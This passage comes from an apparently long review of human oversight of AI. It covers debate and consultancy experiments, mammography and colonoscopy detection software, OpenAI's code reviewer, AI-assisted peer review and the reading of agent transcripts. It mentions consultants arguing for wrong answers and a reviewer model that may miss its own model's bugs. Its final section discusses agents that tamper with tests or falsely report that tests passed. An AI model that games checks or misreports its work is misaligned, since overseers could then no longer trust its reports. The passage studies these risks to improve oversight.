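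The advantage of debate was largest for people with mainstream views, who scored 71% with debate and 56% with consultancy. Consultants who argued for a wrong answer were good at talking them out of correct ones. Across all their sessions, people with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Sceptics scored 69% with debate and 64% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

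In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) used a newer model and less familiar subjects. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technical developments, and the debaters had no hidden source text to draw on. About half of the judges held a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, is more likely to accept a false claim about American policy on them.

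Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise with debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started well below the consultancy group and had more room to improve. The groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance with about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other. The study is therefore better evidence that debate can correct people's false beliefs than that it beats consultancy.

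Even after the debate, more than 40% of judges were wrong. Judges in the debates about hidden stories did much better, perhaps because they could rely on quotes from a text that settled the question. But the topics, people and AI models were also different.

Carro and colleagues got higher accuracy by combining judges' votes. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

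Recchia and colleagues studied a more ordinary situation, in which people knew the AI was usually but not always right. In their first study, showing people arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the items the AI got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In their second study, people did their own research online and became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

One explanation is that people who start from an AI's answer tend to look for evidence that supports it. They may then end up with the same one-sided selection a dishonest consultant would have given them, even though they found every page themselves. So access to sources doesn't guarantee that overseers will see both sides.

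### AI judges as substitutes for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so much recent work on debate uses AI judges. The results so far give little reason to assume people would respond the same way.

When Carro and colleagues showed their debates to AI judges without giving them any prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Both models started out far more accurate than the human judges, so they had less room to improve and could more easily get worse. A debate that lowers a model's accuracy could still help a person who knows almost nothing about the subject.

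AI judges can also do better than people. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges instructed to imitate people of particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for real people. They may be useful judges, but the gap means they imitate those people poorly.

GPT-4-Turbo and human judges also make different kinds of mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when judging debates, while people were underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo also favoured longer arguments, even when they were weaker. Its preference for quotes without arguments is therefore a reason to run the same test with people, but only weak evidence of what that test would show.

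### Pointing or competing verdicts

Both debaters give verdicts, as a verdict-giving assistant does, but they leave the judge with no answer to defer to. Their verdicts contradict each other, and the judge knows that each debater would have argued for its answer whether or not it was true. The judge therefore needs some other reason to choose between them.

When the debaters supply verified quotes, that reason can be the evidence. Debate then works much like having two assistants with opposite interests point to passages and comment on what they are supposed to show. Most of the surveyed judges reported using debates this way, which fits the finding that missing passages caused most consultancy mistakes.

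If the judge has no evidence to check, debate is closer to a contest between two verdicts, and the more convincing one may win. This happened to some people in the ChatGPT study, who saw arguments for both sides but no source text. DeepMind's display of opposing fact-checks included quotes and still didn't help, so quotes alone are not enough to make a debate useful. People also have to read them, and each side needs a chance to answer the other.

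Debate also gives the judge information that ordinary pointing doesn't, because it narrows the question to two answers, one of which is right. In these experiments, the researchers already knew the right answer and made sure that one debater argued for it. An organisation checking a real AI system would need another way to choose the second answer. If both answers were wrong, each debater could expose the other's mistakes, but neither would have a reason to show the judge the passage that supported the right answer.

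## Evidence from tools in everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far were short, and the researchers chose the cases. People who oversee AI at work may use the same tool for years and see very few errors, so they can form habits that a short experiment won't detect. Workplace records can show the effects of those habits, but they seldom include a fair comparison group. For example, clinics that buy a new tool may differ from clinics that don't, and other things may change around the time when they start using it.

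### Mammography software

Medicine has the longest record. In 1998 US regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Few clinics used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying more for its use. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The early studies in its favour had measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms, which is different from how many more cancers a radiologist would find with it.

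The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network, links clinics' mammogram records to cancer registries. A miss is recorded if a radiologist reads a mammogram as clear and the woman is diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The table compares mammograms read with and without the software in two periods.

| | 1998–2002, before clinics adopted it | 1998–2002, after | 2003–2009, without it | 2003–2009, with it |
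|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The earlier figures come from seven clinics that started using the software during the period. After adopting it, they recalled 132 women per 1,000 for further tests, up from 101, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. The rise in the share of cancers detected could easily be due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with the software were from women with cancer.

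A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006 found a smaller increase in false alarms. NEJM Clinician reports that the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 91.9% to 91.4% at centres that adopted the software. The share of cancers detected did not change.

The figures for 2003 to 2009 cover more than 625,000 digital mammograms and show no clear overall benefit or harm from the software. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with it didn't change this result, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

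The most worrying result comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without. They detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Comparing the same radiologists with and without the software removes many differences in skill, but clinics may have used it more often for difficult cases. This was also one of several subgroup analyses, which makes a chance finding more likely. Still, the result fits the laboratory finding that readers tend to miss cancers the software leaves unmarked.

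These radiologists typically used the software for more than 90% of their mammograms, yet they detected cancers at a high rate without it. That rate gives no sign that regular use had damaged their unaided skill, although the records can't show how well they would have read mammograms if they had never used the software.

Useful marks are very rare in routine screening. For every 1,000 women screened, an optimistic estimate is that the software would point out one cancer the radiologist would otherwise have missed, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist has to dismiss nearly every mark and still take the useful one seriously. In a laboratory test where half the mammograms show cancer, marks are much more likely to be right, so readers have less reason to develop a habit of dismissing them.

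The marks may also have changed which cancers radiologists found. In the later period, they found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue, with the software than without it (1.2 per 1,000 compared with 0.9), but they did not find more invasive cancers. The software is good at marking the small calcium deposits that often accompany the early form. An assistant that is better at detecting one kind of problem can change which problems people find, even if the total stays the same.

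A randomised trial would deal with many of the weaknesses in these records, but what it can show depends on which groups it compares. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using the software with two readers working without it. Such a trial can show whether the software is a good substitute for a second reader, but not whether one reader does better with the software's marks than without them.

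The same problem affects trials of newer screening software, which gives each mammogram a risk score. A clinic can use the scores to decide which cases get a second reader. It might then find more cancers because second readers spend their time on the right cases, even if no radiologist judges any mammogram better. Researchers would have to compare readings of the same mammograms by radiologists who had seen the score and radiologists who hadn't to find out how the score affects judgement.

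### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Detection software draws a box around anything that might be a polyp, and the doctor decides what it is. Because the software points to evidence, this is a good test of whether pointing can also weaken a person's unaided judgement.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of this question in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

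The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It remained after statistical adjustment. But the study was not randomised, so the software may not have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations.

The mix of patients is a particular concern because doctors had a choice of methods only in the later period. If they tended to use the software for patients more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. The detection rate in unaided colonoscopies would then fall even if every doctor remained as skilled as before. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only if the records include whatever guided the choice. The doctors averaged only about 42 unaided colonoscopies each before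 the software arrived and 34 after, too few to estimate any one doctor's detection rate precisely.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

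| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, and the rate rose for all seven of them. The experienced doctors showed no clear benefit. Neither group did clearly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced.

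The gains that the less experienced doctors seem to have kept, judging by the 36.3%, mostly reflect a change in which of them did the colonoscopies. Three of the doctors with lower detection rates did 44% of this group's colonoscopies before the software arrived and only 12% after it was removed. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in the two phases (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change).

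The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the change includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. People often improve with practice, as DeepMind's fact-checking raters did. If these doctors would otherwise have improved, a flat result could reflect some harm.

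The two studies also used different measures. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial counted only polyps that doctors judged to be 5 mm or larger. A doctor who had become worse at spotting growths under 5 mm could do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were using the software for some patients while the researchers measured their performance on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If people search less carefully because they are used to a box appearing, they may search carefully again once they know it won't. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used detection software, which could mean they were searching less.

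That would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill, but it could still harm patients. If a hospital's software fails in the afternoon, the doctors on duty will have used it that morning. The Polish study is closer to this situation than the Norwegian trial, which is more like a hospital giving up the software for good. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without the software held steady after it came into use. The doctors were gaining experience throughout, so here too steady rates could hide a loss of skill.

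The less experienced doctors didn't learn from the boxes, which is perhaps more surprising. Pedersen and colleagues had expected these doctors' improvement to last, and people in the nutrition experiments did learn when they had to work out the answer themselves. A box around a polyp leaves the doctor to judge what it is, but the doctor doesn't have to search for it, and detection rates measure skill at searching. Pointing to evidence may help people keep their skill at judging it while giving them less practice at finding it.

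None of these studies compared boxes with software that gives a diagnosis. They suggest that pointing can affect unaided performance, but they don't show whether verdicts affect it more or less.

### A code reviewer that says less

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of its code reviewer, describes a tool used on a much larger scale. The reviewer is a version of the company's Codex model trained to comment on *pull requests*, the proposed changes that programmers submit before adding them to a shared program. It reviews every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

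CriticGPT, OpenAI's earlier critic, became more thorough at the cost of more false alarms. For the deployed reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They wanted comments with a high value of

chance the comment is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would take ten hours to fix later, a comment takes 20 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 30 minutes. A comment on that bug is worth posting if it has more than about an 8% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 15 minutes to fix later, the comment isn't worth posting even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes longer than fixing the bug.

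By this formula, a reviewer should post many doubtful comments about serious bugs, but the formula doesn't account for how false alarms affect the way people treat later comments. Trębacz and colleagues argue that programmers will bypass a slow or noisy tool, so it won't protect anyone, however many bugs it could find. The radiologists had a similar problem, with thousands of false marks for every useful one, and they had little control over how many marks they saw. OpenAI's programmers can change the balance with written instructions, for instance by asking for more comments on critical code and fewer on a personal notebook.

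When GPT-5 reviewed code and saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code. Further training made its comments more precise.

Trębacz and colleagues keep this reviewer separate from the automated checks they use to train code-writing models. Those checks can raise more false alarms because no programmer has to read each alarm. They can also use extra information about what the code is meant to do, which a reviewer of real work often has to guess.

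Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that they took many of the comments seriously, but not how many comments were right. A programmer may make a harmless change because that is quicker than arguing, or ignore a correct warning because the deadline is close. Over 80% of reactions to comments were positive, but that figure covers only people who reacted.

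Even experts find the comments hard to judge. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of close work that it was right. Experienced engineers hired to grade comments had trouble too, because they were judging code they hadn't written and didn't have to maintain. In the example above, if a check takes an hour instead of 20 minutes, the threshold for posting a comment rises from about 8% to about 14%. Many programmers would presumably give up before the hour was over, and some correct comments would then count as false alarms.

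A lack of comments from the reviewer may be a bigger problem for oversight than the comments it makes. It comments on only 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, so most of them come back with no findings to check. Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on the review as verification, and might assume that code was safe to deploy if the reviewer approved it. Posting only the surest findings makes each comment more trustworthy, but it also lets more bugs pass without comment, so a lack of comments becomes a less reliable sign that the code is safe.

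Trębacz and colleagues report fewer cases in which merged code later needed a bug fix. They take this as a sign that the reviewer reduces the number of bugs that get merged. But they give no figures or comparison group, and the models that write the code were also changing. To test for over-reliance, OpenAI could plant bugs that the reviewer is known to miss and compare how many of those bugs programmers catch with and without a clean review on the screen.

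Another concern is that the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. On a set of known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of those in code written by people than of those in code written by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing power. Programmers also acted on 46% of its comments about Codex's code, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both. The gap could reflect differences in the bugs or in how much programmers care about code they didn't write. But it could also mean that the model tends to miss the same kinds of mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it, which would leave more for people to catch in code they didn't write.

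### Peer review without a score

Scientific reviewers find faults in a paper and recommend whether to accept it, and an AI system can help with either task. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever writes the critique, human or AI, should not also turn it into a score that counts towards the decision.

They propose that a second reviewer ask three questions about any judgement that could affect the outcome. Does the paper support the claim? Does the judgement interpret the paper correctly? Is the problem serious enough to justify its influence on the decision? The last question matters because a critique can be true but trivial, as some of the AI-written critiques of summaries were.

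Wang and colleagues tried their design on one real borderline submission. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique without giving a score. Four people recorded where they agreed with it, where they disagreed and what it had left out, then formed their own judgements. In a separate track, the AI read reviews that people had already written and gave each the rating that best matched its text. This showed that some reviewers' scores did not fit their reasoning. An experienced area chair, the person who weighs the reviews, received the results of both tracks.

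All four people found it easier to check the AI's critique than to write an ordinary review. This may be partly because only two of them chose to consult the paper. A person can't tell what a critique has left out without knowing what is in the paper. The area chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder.

The trial involved only one paper and four supervisors, so it can show only that the procedure is workable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers would find it difficult to show more even with thousands of papers. They have no reliable way to check a judgment of a paper's novelty or importance at the time of review, so they can't sort cases by whether the AI was right. They could plant errors in methods or calculations, but this would test only part of what reviewers do. A critique that lists eight serious problems also implies rejection, even without a score.

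A different approach is to have the AI comment on the human's review, much as the blood-bank program criticised technologists' work. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised study of about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, which tested whether feedback from a language model could improve review quality. A randomised study of that size can detect small effects on the reviews. But a review can become clearer and more specific while still missing an error that should have led to the paper's rejection, so review quality alone isn't an adequate measure of oversight.

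### Reading what an AI agent did

AI agents, which carry out long tasks through many separate actions, can produce transcripts too long for an overseer to read in full. Some tools answer questions about a transcript and cite supporting passages. An overseer might ask whether the agent tampered with any tests and get the answer "no" with links to five passages. The overseer may not follow the links, and even if they do, five passages can't rule out tampering elsewhere.

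Researchers could measure how such a tool affects reviewers by planting misconduct in real transcripts, including in passages the tool doesn't cite. One group of reviewers would see the tool's answer and citations, another would see only the citations, and a third would have ordinary text search. The most useful figure would be the share of misconduct each group catches when the tool's answer is wrong. The researchers should also record how often people open the citations and how much of the uncited text they read.

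Citations from transcripts have a further weakness that quotes from a story or a reference work don't, because the agent under review may have written the cited passage. A link to a line where the agent reports that all tests passed proves only that the agent wrote that line. A link to the test output is better evidence, provided the agent couldn't alter the tests or the record of their results.
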